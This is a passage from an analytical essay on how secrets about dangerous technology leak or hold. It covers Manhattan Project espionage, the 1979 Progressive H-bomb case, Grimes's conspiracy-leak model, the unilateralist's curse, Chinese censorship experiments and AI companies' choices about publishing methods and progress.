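Secrecy hid far less from the Soviet Union than from Americans. A Soviet participant estimated after the war that spies had supplied about 10,000 typed pages. Many of the spies were communists, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, which made passing on secrets easier to justify. Ord cites common estimates that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years. Based on these leaks, he guesses that even a group as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would lose its key ideas to a rival between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that AI developers cannot count on a long lead at the end for safety work. He admits that only the Soviets spied this well, and that their circumstances may have been unusual.

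Hiroshima showed governments that a large enough bomb programme would work. Before 1945, a government deciding whether to pay for one risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. If a government valued the bomb at ten times the cost of a full programme, it should have paid only if it thought the chance of success was above 10%, and in 1940 a sensible official could have put the chance below that. The Soviet government greatly expanded its project immediately after Hiroshima and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after the bombing.

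This supports Wiener's view that the possibility of the bomb was the secret most worth keeping. There is less support for his further claim that anyone who knew it was possible could succeed independently in a few years. Counting from 1945, the Soviet Union took four years, but with the help of spies. Britain took seven, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, while France took fifteen and China nineteen. Some of the delay came from politics and money, and some from a shortage of uranium. By the end of the war, America and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The head of the Soviet project thought that the uranium his country seized in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year, which matches the low end of the estimate for the time saved by all the spying.

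Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published its own history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, expected scientists to scatter to universities after the war and begin to talk. An official account would show them what they could discuss, and he could threaten to prosecute anyone who went further. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes the publication as a very delicate game between openness and secrecy. Smyth even described Szilard's campaign and Joliot-Curie's refusal. A recent magazine article called the publication a misinformation coup, but von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, objects that Groves had openly stated its purpose, which was to release what he safely could. Groves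 withheld information without lying about it.

The first version of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about a problem that can interfere with a reactor, and somebody removed it before the second version appeared. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. Ord thinks the rest of the report did little more for them than confirm what their spies had reported, though it would have greatly helped a country without spies.

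### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and producing their materials. Under most secrecy law, an official decides to classify a document. Under this Act, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until the government releases it, which lawyers call "born secret". A private citizen who works out a weapon idea without access to official papers may have no right to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists, in its account of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, notes that the government had last used this power over private work in 2001.

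The rule's best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, wrote an article on how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He wanted to show that the secrecy around them was hollow. Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*). The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, but the magazine refused. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication.

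Later that month Warren extended the ban. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to thermonuclear annihilation. Bostrom would later make the same argument from existential stakes about rare disasters, with the same gap. Warren's reasoning addresses how bad the outcome would be, but not how much an article assembled from encyclopedias would raise its probability.

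Scientists who knew the subject disagreed about that. Morland's *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* recounts that the judge relied on a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, while Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory, became the magazine's main witness. The lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not need to show that anyone had leaked the information, or that an official had ever classified it.

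The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the case after others published much the same information, and the magazine ran the article in November. Morland's account became the standard description of the hydrogen bomb, partly because readers took the lawsuit as confirmation that the journalist had guessed well. If the government had ignored him, few people outside the magazine's readership would have heard of his account, and those who did would have had no way to tell whether it was right.

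There's no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Five countries already had them, and a lack of the kind of information it contained was not the main obstacle for the others. Many scientists had made similar arguments since 1945. Wellerstein (2008) describes their long fight against the idea that a single "atomic secret" separated countries with a bomb from those without one.

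### Skills that documents do not carry

Some of what bomb makers know has never been written down, so there is no document to steal or censor. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, describes explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and store in a file. *Tacit knowledge* is what they haven't put into words and perhaps can't, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal. People acquire it by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.

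In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If governments stopped designing the weapons and trained no new designers, that knowledge would be lost when the last designers died. Nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

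In The Independent, the two sociologists gave the example of the physicist Eugene Wigner, who advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Britain took seven years after Hiroshima to test its own bomb, which also fits the argument fairly well, since even people who had been at Los Alamos had to learn the parts of the job that others had done there.

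But the same dates fit other explanations, such as Britain's lack of money after the war. And an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests a limit to how much design depends on inherited skill. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and within about three years they produced a design that experts judged credible. They never had to make the materials or build the device, though, and a machinist's feel for metal would have mattered there. The word "qualified" in MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim is also important, because a society that had lost the skill would still know that the weapons were possible and would presumably have better computers than the first designers did.

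The great advantage of uninvention over censorship is that nobody has to stop anyone from speaking, because skills fade when people stop practising them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea by treating a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, all of which a country would have to take apart to make disarmament last. Dath ilan's leaders mothballed their cities and hid their books, but if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a few generations without practice would have destroyed some dangerous abilities even if the books had remained available.

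### Method, possibility and pace in the nuclear case

The table sorts the main secrets by what people were trying to hide.

| Secret | What it concealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission, 1939 | Possibility | The French published within weeks |
| Existence of the American project | Possibility | Spies reported it and Flyorov inferred it, both by early 1942 |
| Proof that a bomb works | Possibility | The secret ended at Hiroshima |
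| Carbon measurement, 1940 | Method | Germany stayed confused for a while but lacked good graphite anyway |
| Idea of plutonium, 1940 | Method | Germany and Britain found it independently; Soviet spies obtained it in 1943 |
| Bomb designs, 1943–45 | Method | Soviet spies obtained them |
| Basic idea of the hydrogen bomb | Method | Other states developed such bombs; a journalist pieced the idea together by 1979 |

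The table omits the pace of progress because for most of the war nobody knew it well enough to hide it. In 1941 British experts estimated that a plant able to supply ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the corresponding American plants cost more than forty times as much. Progress was too uneven to extrapolate from the work of 1939 to a date in 1945. Each side could only guess how far the other had got, and their guesses were very different.

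The Americans hurried because they assumed that Germany was ahead, while the Germans seem to have assumed that nobody was close. In early 1942 the German army asked whether the research would yield anything useful in the foreseeable future, decided that it would not affect the war, and handed it to a civilian ministry, just as the Americans were about to commit fully. Several captured German physicists, including Heisenberg, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, as secret British recordings show. If German leaders had known in 1942 how fast the Americans were about to move, they might have found the coke and the money. This is a better argument for hiding pace than the graphite story, though shortages might have stopped a larger German project anyway.

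German secrecy about the pace of its nuclear programme helped sustain the American one. The German programme was small and slow, and a reliable report of that would have removed the main reason for the American effort. Ord finds it puzzling that America and Britain spied so little on German physicists until late in the war. By the time American investigators reached the German laboratories and saw how little progress had been made, the American bomb was nearly finished, and the project continued without its original justification.

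The Soviet Union then concealed its own pace almost completely. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet bomb test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September, after the Americans detected its fallout. Four months later he ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb.

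## What would have to be hidden, and how it would come out

The Soviet Union hid the pace of its bomb project from foreigners who had never seen the work, whereas dath ilan's leaders have to hide from people who use computers every day how fast computers once improved. They do this by hiding all of history. In Brennan's story, Vellam objects that this is far more than they need to hide, because "the more quickly computers developed, the less history you'd have to bubble" ("bubbling" is the dath ilani word for screening off).

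### How much history the secret needs

The arithmetic supports Vellam's argument. A trillionfold improvement in computers is about 40 doublings, so if their power doubles every *d* years, it takes 40*d* years. The whole record covers 80 years if the doubling time is two years and 800 if it is 20, but in the second case progress is so slow that there is much less to hide.

But Vellam assumes that the censors only need to cover the years in which computers improved. If they hid the last 200 years and left everything earlier in the libraries, readers would learn that nobody had computers 200 years ago, and they can see computers around them now. A trillionfold improvement in at most 200 years means that computing power doubled at least every five years on average, so readers would learn roughly what the censors wanted to hide. With a gap of 2,000 years, they could conclude only that it doubled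 at least every 50 years, and with 10,000 years, at least every 250. A longer gap hides the pace better, which is a reason to hide more history than Vellam allows.

The censors could instead try to hide how long the gap is, but the surviving records would make that difficult. If an old chronicle mentions a solar eclipse, for example, an astronomer may be able to calculate when its author lived.

The Keeper instead tells Vellam that he is forgetting other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. Vellam replies that he doesn't believe engineered pandemics appeared at the same time as writing. Earth's history mostly supports him. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 and first spliced genes between organisms in the 1970s. Some dangerous technologies have much older precursors. Chinese alchemists were making gunpowder by the ninth century, and farmers have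 been changing plants and animals through breeding for about 10,000 years. But those early stages were slow, so reading about them wouldn't contradict a citizen's belief that technology improves slowly or not at all.

The Keeper could have made a better argument based on technology in general. Someone who saw thousands of years of slow change followed by three centuries of rapid change might expect computers to improve rapidly too, even without any records about computers. Hiding the three rapid centuries would remove that comparison, but the short gap it left would reveal the pace. So a government that wanted to hide the pace might sensibly hide several thousand years.

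Human evolution happened much earlier than that, and people can learn little from it about how fast machines improve. It could help somebody estimate how hard intelligence is to produce, which is why Cotra used the computation performed by evolution as one of her reference points. Neither character mentions this reason to hide it, and it is a weak one, because Cotra's figure for evolution was so large that learning it would hardly make anyone hurry.

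### What shows the pace without an archive

People could also work out the pace from everyday objects as well as historical records. Two computer chips would be enough if their dates were known. Intel's 4004, from 1971, has 2,300 transistors, and Apple's M1, from 2020, has 16 billion. That is almost 23 doublings in 49 years, or one about every 26 months. Without the dates, people would know how much computers had improved but not how quickly. But manufacturers often print dates on their parts, so the censors would have to collect old machines from every attic and rubbish dump.

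Second-hand prices are harder to hide, because anyone who has sold an old computer has a rough idea of the pace of progress. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a four-year-old computer should sell for about a quarter of its original price, even if it works perfectly. If the doubling time were 50 years, it would lose only about 5% of its price.

But prices depend on the current pace of progress, not the past one. Computing in dath ilan really has stalled, so shop prices there match what people believe. Probably the best feature of the fictional plan is that the leaders slowed the technology down, so they have to hide only the past. A government that let chip makers keep improving their chips would also have to explain each year's new models.

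Living memory is a problem for longer. A person who was 20 when progress stopped could still describe it to her grandchildren 60 years later. The leaders could ask her whole generation to keep quiet, and dath ilani might agree, but hundreds of millions of people would then know the secret from the start. Cryonics makes this worse because it preserves the witnesses.

Software and textbooks also contain traces of past progress. Programmers in the 1960s often stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, and their successors had to repair the programs before the year 2000. A student who came across such a program might work out that memory used to be far more expensive, and she could estimate how much more from the trouble people took to save it. The censors could remove this evidence only by having engineers rewrite the software from scratch.

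Physics is the hardest of these to remove. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real chips use thousands of times more, so a physicist who knows the limit can calculate that computers have plenty of room to improve, though not how soon they will. Robert Dennard, also at IBM, came closer to predicting the pace when he and his colleagues showed in 1974 that a smaller transistor switches faster while the power used per unit area of the chip stays about the same. A dath ilani engineer who worked this out would expect computers to improve as quickly as factories could shrink their transistors, and would wonder why the factories had stopped.

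Removing all this evidence leaves gaps, and some people look for them. Vellam found the empty triangle in the Pacific by charting the trade routes himself. He had to compile the data because nobody had published any, which he also found suspicious. He had also noticed that certain academics quietly disappeared and that nobody wrote papers on certain topics. Flyorov reasoned the same way from gaps in American physics journals in 1942.

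### A discovery that two groups made

A secret can come out even if nobody leaks it or notices a gap, because somebody else may make the same discovery. This happened with public-key cryptography, which allows people who have never met to exchange secret messages. Each person publishes a key for locking messages and keeps a separate, private key for unlocking them.

James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a method in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related one the next year. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, shortly after Ellis died. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea together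 with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a method essentially the same as Cocks's.

GCHQ kept the public from learning for 24 years that Cocks had been first. But governments had his method to themselves for only about four years, because the mathematics was open to anyone who thought about the problem. So GCHQ could hide its lead much more easily than it could hold back the field. This suggests that secrecy would work better for a laboratory concealing its own progress than for a government trying to prevent progress elsewhere.

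Faster computers are harder to rediscover than a piece of mathematics, because chip factories take a long time to build. Regulators can monitor factories and stop an engineer from testing her theory about smaller transistors, but they can't easily stop her from coming up with it.

### Counting the people who know

Governance must also trust everybody who enforces the policy. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last when many people share it. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, would require an impossible amount of discretion. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose, then the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

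$$\varphi = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Grimes then gave the chance that the secret is out after *t* years as

$$L = 1-e^{-t\varphi}$$

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals: the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders and took six years as the time to exposure, which gave a *p* of 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gave 4.20 in a million and the FBI case 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators.

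The table applies his formulas and his lowest *p* to secrets of different sizes.

| Insiders | Chance that at least one leaks in a year (*φ*) | Exposed within 1 year (*L*) | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 34% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a million insiders, the chance that somebody leaks in the first year is 98%, and since Grimes assumes that any leak exposes the secret, the chance of exposure should also be 98%. He gets 63% because his second formula uses *φ*, a probability, as if it were the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula can never give more than 63% for the first year, even if everyone on Earth is in on the secret. This makes little practical difference, as a million people would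 have a 95% chance of exposing the secret within about three years by his method, and within nine months if the chance of exposure is simply the chance of a leak.

A million insiders is a plausible number for dath ilan, since it would be only one person in a thousand and the secret project is supposed to take a fifth of the world's smart people. Under Grimes's figures, a government could tell only 125 people if it wanted to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for a century. For a million people to stay within the same limit, *p* would have to be about 8,000 times lower than his lowest estimate, or one leak per two billion person-years of secrecy.

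### What is wrong with the model

Critics found a mathematical error within days. Grimes had also considered secrets whose keepers gradually die, and his graphs for those cases showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) objected that an exposed secret cannot become secret again, just as dead patients cannot come back to life. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula five weeks later in *Correction*. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of insiders.

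The data are a bigger problem. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Martin Robbins (2017) objected that three cases were far too few and that the numbers of insiders were guesses. He said Grimes had counted the NSA's whole workforce, "from director down to janitor", when the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew about PRISM, *p* would be about 100 times higher. The journal's editor replied to such complaints that three estimates were better than none, which is true but doesn't show that the estimates are good.

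In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen pointed to an error in the opposite direction. Hagen noted that all three of Grimes's cases were secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so people may be much better at keeping secrets than these cases suggest. Hagen also argued that Grimes exaggerated how many people a conspiracy needs. To test the theory that the Moon landings were faked, Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have known, but Hagen thought a few hundred might be enough.

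That change alone could reverse the conclusion. With 400 insiders, the chance of exposure within 50 years is 8% using Grimes's lowest *p* and 99% using the *p* from the FBI case. The model is too imprecise to show which figure is right, because the highest and lowest of its three estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 60.

Hagen's best objection is that leaks often don't expose anything. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, a technician named Mark Klein alleged that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but not much came of it. Two NSA employees also spoke out and had little effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to two major newspapers, also without effect.

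The atomic bomb project illustrates both sides of this dispute. If all 125,000 people who worked on it at its peak had known its purpose for three years, Grimes's formulas would give a 70% chance of exposure. But most of them didn't know its purpose, and the project stayed secret from the American public but not from Soviet spies.

In dath ilan, a leaker who only claimed that computers used to improve quickly would probably sound like a crank. Dath ilani children learn at school that people constantly accuse the Keepers of conspiracies that don't exist, so a true accusation would be hard to pick out from the many false ones. A leaker who walked out with a chip ten times faster than any in the shops would be much harder to dismiss.

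### When one well-meaning person is enough

Grimes's *p* covers every kind of leak, from drunken boasting to a crisis of conscience. Leaks of conscience have a peculiar feature, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed. Suppose ten people could each release a secret, and releasing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

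$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} = 0.65$$

So the secret gets out 65% of the time, even though nobody is selfish and each person is right 90% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win it and pay too much. When anyone can act alone, the group's decision depends on its most optimistic member, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

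In their clearest real example, which has nothing to do with secrets, a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Their nuclear examples are less clear. Besides the *Progressive* case, they describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that fission might make an enormous explosion possible. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues write that he triggered the British bomb project on his own. That seems too strong, since George Thomson had already warned the British government in the spring of 1939. If several people are about to reveal the same thing, stopping one of them achieves little.

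### Remedies for the curse

The ten people could remedy this by discussing the matter before anyone acts, but they may not know of each other. And if the facts themselves are dangerous, discussing them can cause the harm the group is trying to avoid. Dath ilan's highest Keeper had this problem when she asked the 324 Representatives to act without hearing her reasons.

Someone deciding whether to release a secret can allow for the judgment of the others who know it, even if she can't consult them. If any of them had wanted to release it, it would already be out, so her choice matters only if they have all decided against release. That is evidence that she is mistaken if she favors release. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value of acting averages zero and people's errors are typically about as large as the differences in true value. Someone deciding alone should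 act whenever her estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse afflicts people who ignore their situation, so letting people act independently doesn't inevitably cause it. But to avoid it, a person has to know, or at least guess, how many others are in the same position. A dath ilani who deduces the truth about computers alone in her room may think she is the only one.

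The simplest remedy is to agree on who decides. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person choose. In the example of ten people, this reduces the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 10%. A majority vote reduces that chance to about 0.015%, because six or more of the ten would have to independently make the same mistake. If they can't hold a vote, each can try to imagine how one would go.

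These figures depend on people making mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading report, they will all be wrong together, and a vote will be no better than asking any one of them. In a society where everyone had the same education and trusted the same Keepers, many errors would be shared.

Voting can also keep a secret hidden when it ought to come out. Suppose release would be good, but each of the ten has only a 30% chance of seeing that. The secret has a 97% chance of coming out if anyone can act alone, but only a 5% chance if they vote. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the problem and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an imagined vote might include the people affected as well as those able to leak, and the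 American public might have voted for release. Ellsberg could at least guess what the public would want, but it is much harder to imagine how people would vote on a danger they have never heard of.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that their principle does badly when tested against history, since it would have required Galileo to defer to the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission and defends acting without society's consent. Two of their replies are that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others, and that scholars in Galileo's time may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. Neither reply shows that today's scientists are too independent. But most earlier mavericks risked much less if they were wrong, so their successes are weak evidence about technologies that could kill everyone.

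### Censorship that leaks and still works

Leaks ruin a secret only if it depends on nobody knowing. China's government censors the internet, but anyone willing to pay a few dollars a month for the right software can usually get around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when this barrier is removed. From 2015 to 2017, they randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing either to the usual censored internet or to free access to an uncensored one (SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*). They followed the students for 18 months.

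Free access alone made no difference to how much politically sensitive information the students sought out. Chen and Yang then let some of them earn $2.50 for each quiz whose answers required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, an offer that lasted four months, according to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. After the payments stopped, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on foreign news sites than students who had received access alone. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month themselves to keep the access.

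Three and a half minutes of reading a week was enough to change the students' views. Lantern reports that the median student who had received both access and encouragement moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. The students became more pessimistic about China's economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan to leave the country. Chen and Yang found that only a little of the information spread to other students. They fitted a simple model to the results and concluded that the censorship might survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to an uncensored internet.

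Yang told the American Economic Association that people had thought of censorship in terms of the supply of information, and that they also had to think about demand. Demand probably matters for hiding the pace of computing too. Most people have never looked up a graph of transistor counts and wouldn't even if they had free access to one.

But the Chinese government can tolerate some well-informed citizens, because a few of them can't overthrow it. Hiding the pace of technology, by contrast, has to stop the few people who might start a dangerous project, and they are likely to be the most curious people in the population. The behavior of an average student who ignores the *New York Times* doesn't predict what Vellam would do. The experiment is therefore evidence that leaky censorship can shape public opinion, but it gives little reason to think such censorship can prevent an invention.

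Censorship can also backfire, especially when it is sudden. China's government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests for democracy in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts compared millions of actions by social media users in China before and after the block in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Many users wanted their photographs back, and millions of people got virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. These also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. They joined Twitter and Facebook, read banned political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists, though they had not been particularly political before.

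The protests may explain some of this interest, since they began at almost the same time as the block. But it makes sense that people will go to more trouble to recover something they used every day than to find something they have never seen. Dath ilan's children grow up without history and don't miss it, but the generation that had to give up its books knew what it was losing and would have been the one to resist. The stories avoid this problem by making that generation unusually willing to cooperate.

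### What the Keepers' bids give away

The Keepers have a further problem because they act publicly on what they know. When they bid against a proposal in a prediction market, everyone can see which proposal they opposed. Informed traders in ordinary markets try to avoid this. The economist Albert Kyle showed in 1985 how someone with inside information can profit by trading gradually, so that his orders are hidden among those of people who trade for other reasons. The Keepers can't hide their bids this way, because the bids stop a project only if people notice them.

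A pattern of bids can reveal much more than a single bid. Suppose 2% of all proposals concern computing, and the Keepers make three unexplained bids, all against computing proposals. If they chose their targets without regard to subject, the chance of this would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A dath ilani character admits that he has noticed inscrutable bids in markets he follows, and adds that publishing a complete list of them wouldn't be helpful. He is right, because the list would show which subjects the Keepers fear.

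The Keepers could disguise the pattern with decoys. To make computing only 2% of their bids, they would have to oppose 49 harmless proposals in other subjects for each dangerous one. Civilization would lose 49 projects it might have wanted, and the Keepers would mislead the public about all of them. A plausible wrong explanation, like the same character's guess that "computer-science" damages some people's thinking, would disguise the pattern with less loss.

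Readers of the stories have argued about whether the risk is worth taking. One pointed out that the Keepers can't both demonstrate their ability to predict and keep what they know confidential. Another answered that stopping dangerous computing projects is the whole purpose of the secret, so the Keepers should be willing to give up some secrecy to do it. That seems right for a project close to succeeding. If a project is far from succeeding, it might be better to wait and let it fail on its own. The Keepers could also trade among themselves in a private market, which would give them good forecasts without informing anybody else, but they couldn't use its prices to persuade the public to drop a proposal.

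Opposing a project reveals that a subject is dangerous, but not how fast it could advance. Markets on the pace of progress would reveal more. If traders could bet on whether computers will double in speed within ten years, the Keepers could safely let the price stay low, because Governance will make sure that it doesn't happen. A conditional market would be dangerous, such as one on whether computers *would* double in speed if Civilization spent ten times as much on them. The Keepers know that the answer is probably yes, and if they traded on it, the price would reveal what they know. If they stay out, the price can stay wrong indefinitely. Conditional markets normally refund every bet when the condition isn't met, and Governance will never allow the spending, so an engineer who knew better couldn't profit from being right.

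The Keepers sometimes trade in the markets on whether the frozen dead will live again. The character who reports the 97% price thinks it would be absurdly high for any ordinary forecast about the distant future. He concludes from it that the Keepers must be able to do things nobody else knows about, though he has no idea what those things are.

The Keepers' honesty also gives them away. They never lie, so when Vellam presents his theory to one, he listens for what she avoids saying. She criticises his assumptions and evidence but never tells him he is wrong, which he takes as confirmation. Intelligence agencies deal with the same problem by refusing to confirm or deny anything, including rumours that are obviously false. A Keeper could do the same, but then she could not reassure a citizen whose theory really was nonsense.

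## How AI developers and governments withhold or disclose progress

AI companies hide most of their methods but advertise most of their progress, whereas dath ilan's leaders teach much of the theory and hide the pace of progress. An AI company can also withhold its models, and may use a new one for months before any customer sees it.

### MIRI's silence and GPT-2's slow release

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, tried one of the strictest policies. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

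MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives both practical and safety reasons for withholding research. Soares thought that half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders and would take a long time to explain. He also worried that a better theory of how to make AI safe might help people make it more powerful. MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether its work would resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but never made ordinary calculations faster, or probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares added that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, because in public they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked.

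He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences of such a step, but it generated very little. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main secret project had "largely failed", and that he didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders had even less information. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, though a critic who had seen the work might have found a flaw sooner. MIRI kept most of its research private, but by 2024 it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and favoured candour as a default.

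In an experiment early in 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a program that generates text, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models got bigger. By the final release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also conceded in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that motivated people could build such models themselves.

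The lack of misuse might mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and nobody ran a comparison to find out which. Either way, OpenAI published a paper on the model and its abilities at the start, so it did not hide the pace of progress or much of the method.

### What companies withhold now

OpenAI became much more secretive about its methods. It had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave the model's exam results but not its size, design, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its position against competitors.

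Commercial and safety motives for secrecy are hard to separate because the same papers are valuable to rivals and useful to reckless developers. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. One later estimate is that it reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. A company that kept a comparable discovery secret would both protect its profits and slow its competitors, and it could truthfully give either reason. It is less certain that secrecy would slow the whole field. If companies could not keep such discoveries secret, they would have less reason to fund the research, so openness might eventually slow progress too.

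A company that cared only about safety would still share warnings with its rivals. Some leading developers have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the full agreement is not public, as noted in the discussion under *On closed-door AI safety research*. So outsiders can't check what the companies must share or what happens if they don't.

Secrecy about models is mostly temporary, but it matters more as companies use their own models for research. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Governments and journalists can test a released model, but they have to rely on the developer for information about a model that only the developer's staff can use. Anthropic plans to narrow this gap by placing outside evaluators inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic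 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access comparable to an employee's.

AI companies have good commercial reasons to publicise how fast they are progressing, since investors pay for growth. They are more careful about releasing the evidence. Anthropic, for example, kept much of it out of METR's November 2026 report. Without that evidence, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's claims about its pace are true.

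### A treaty against research

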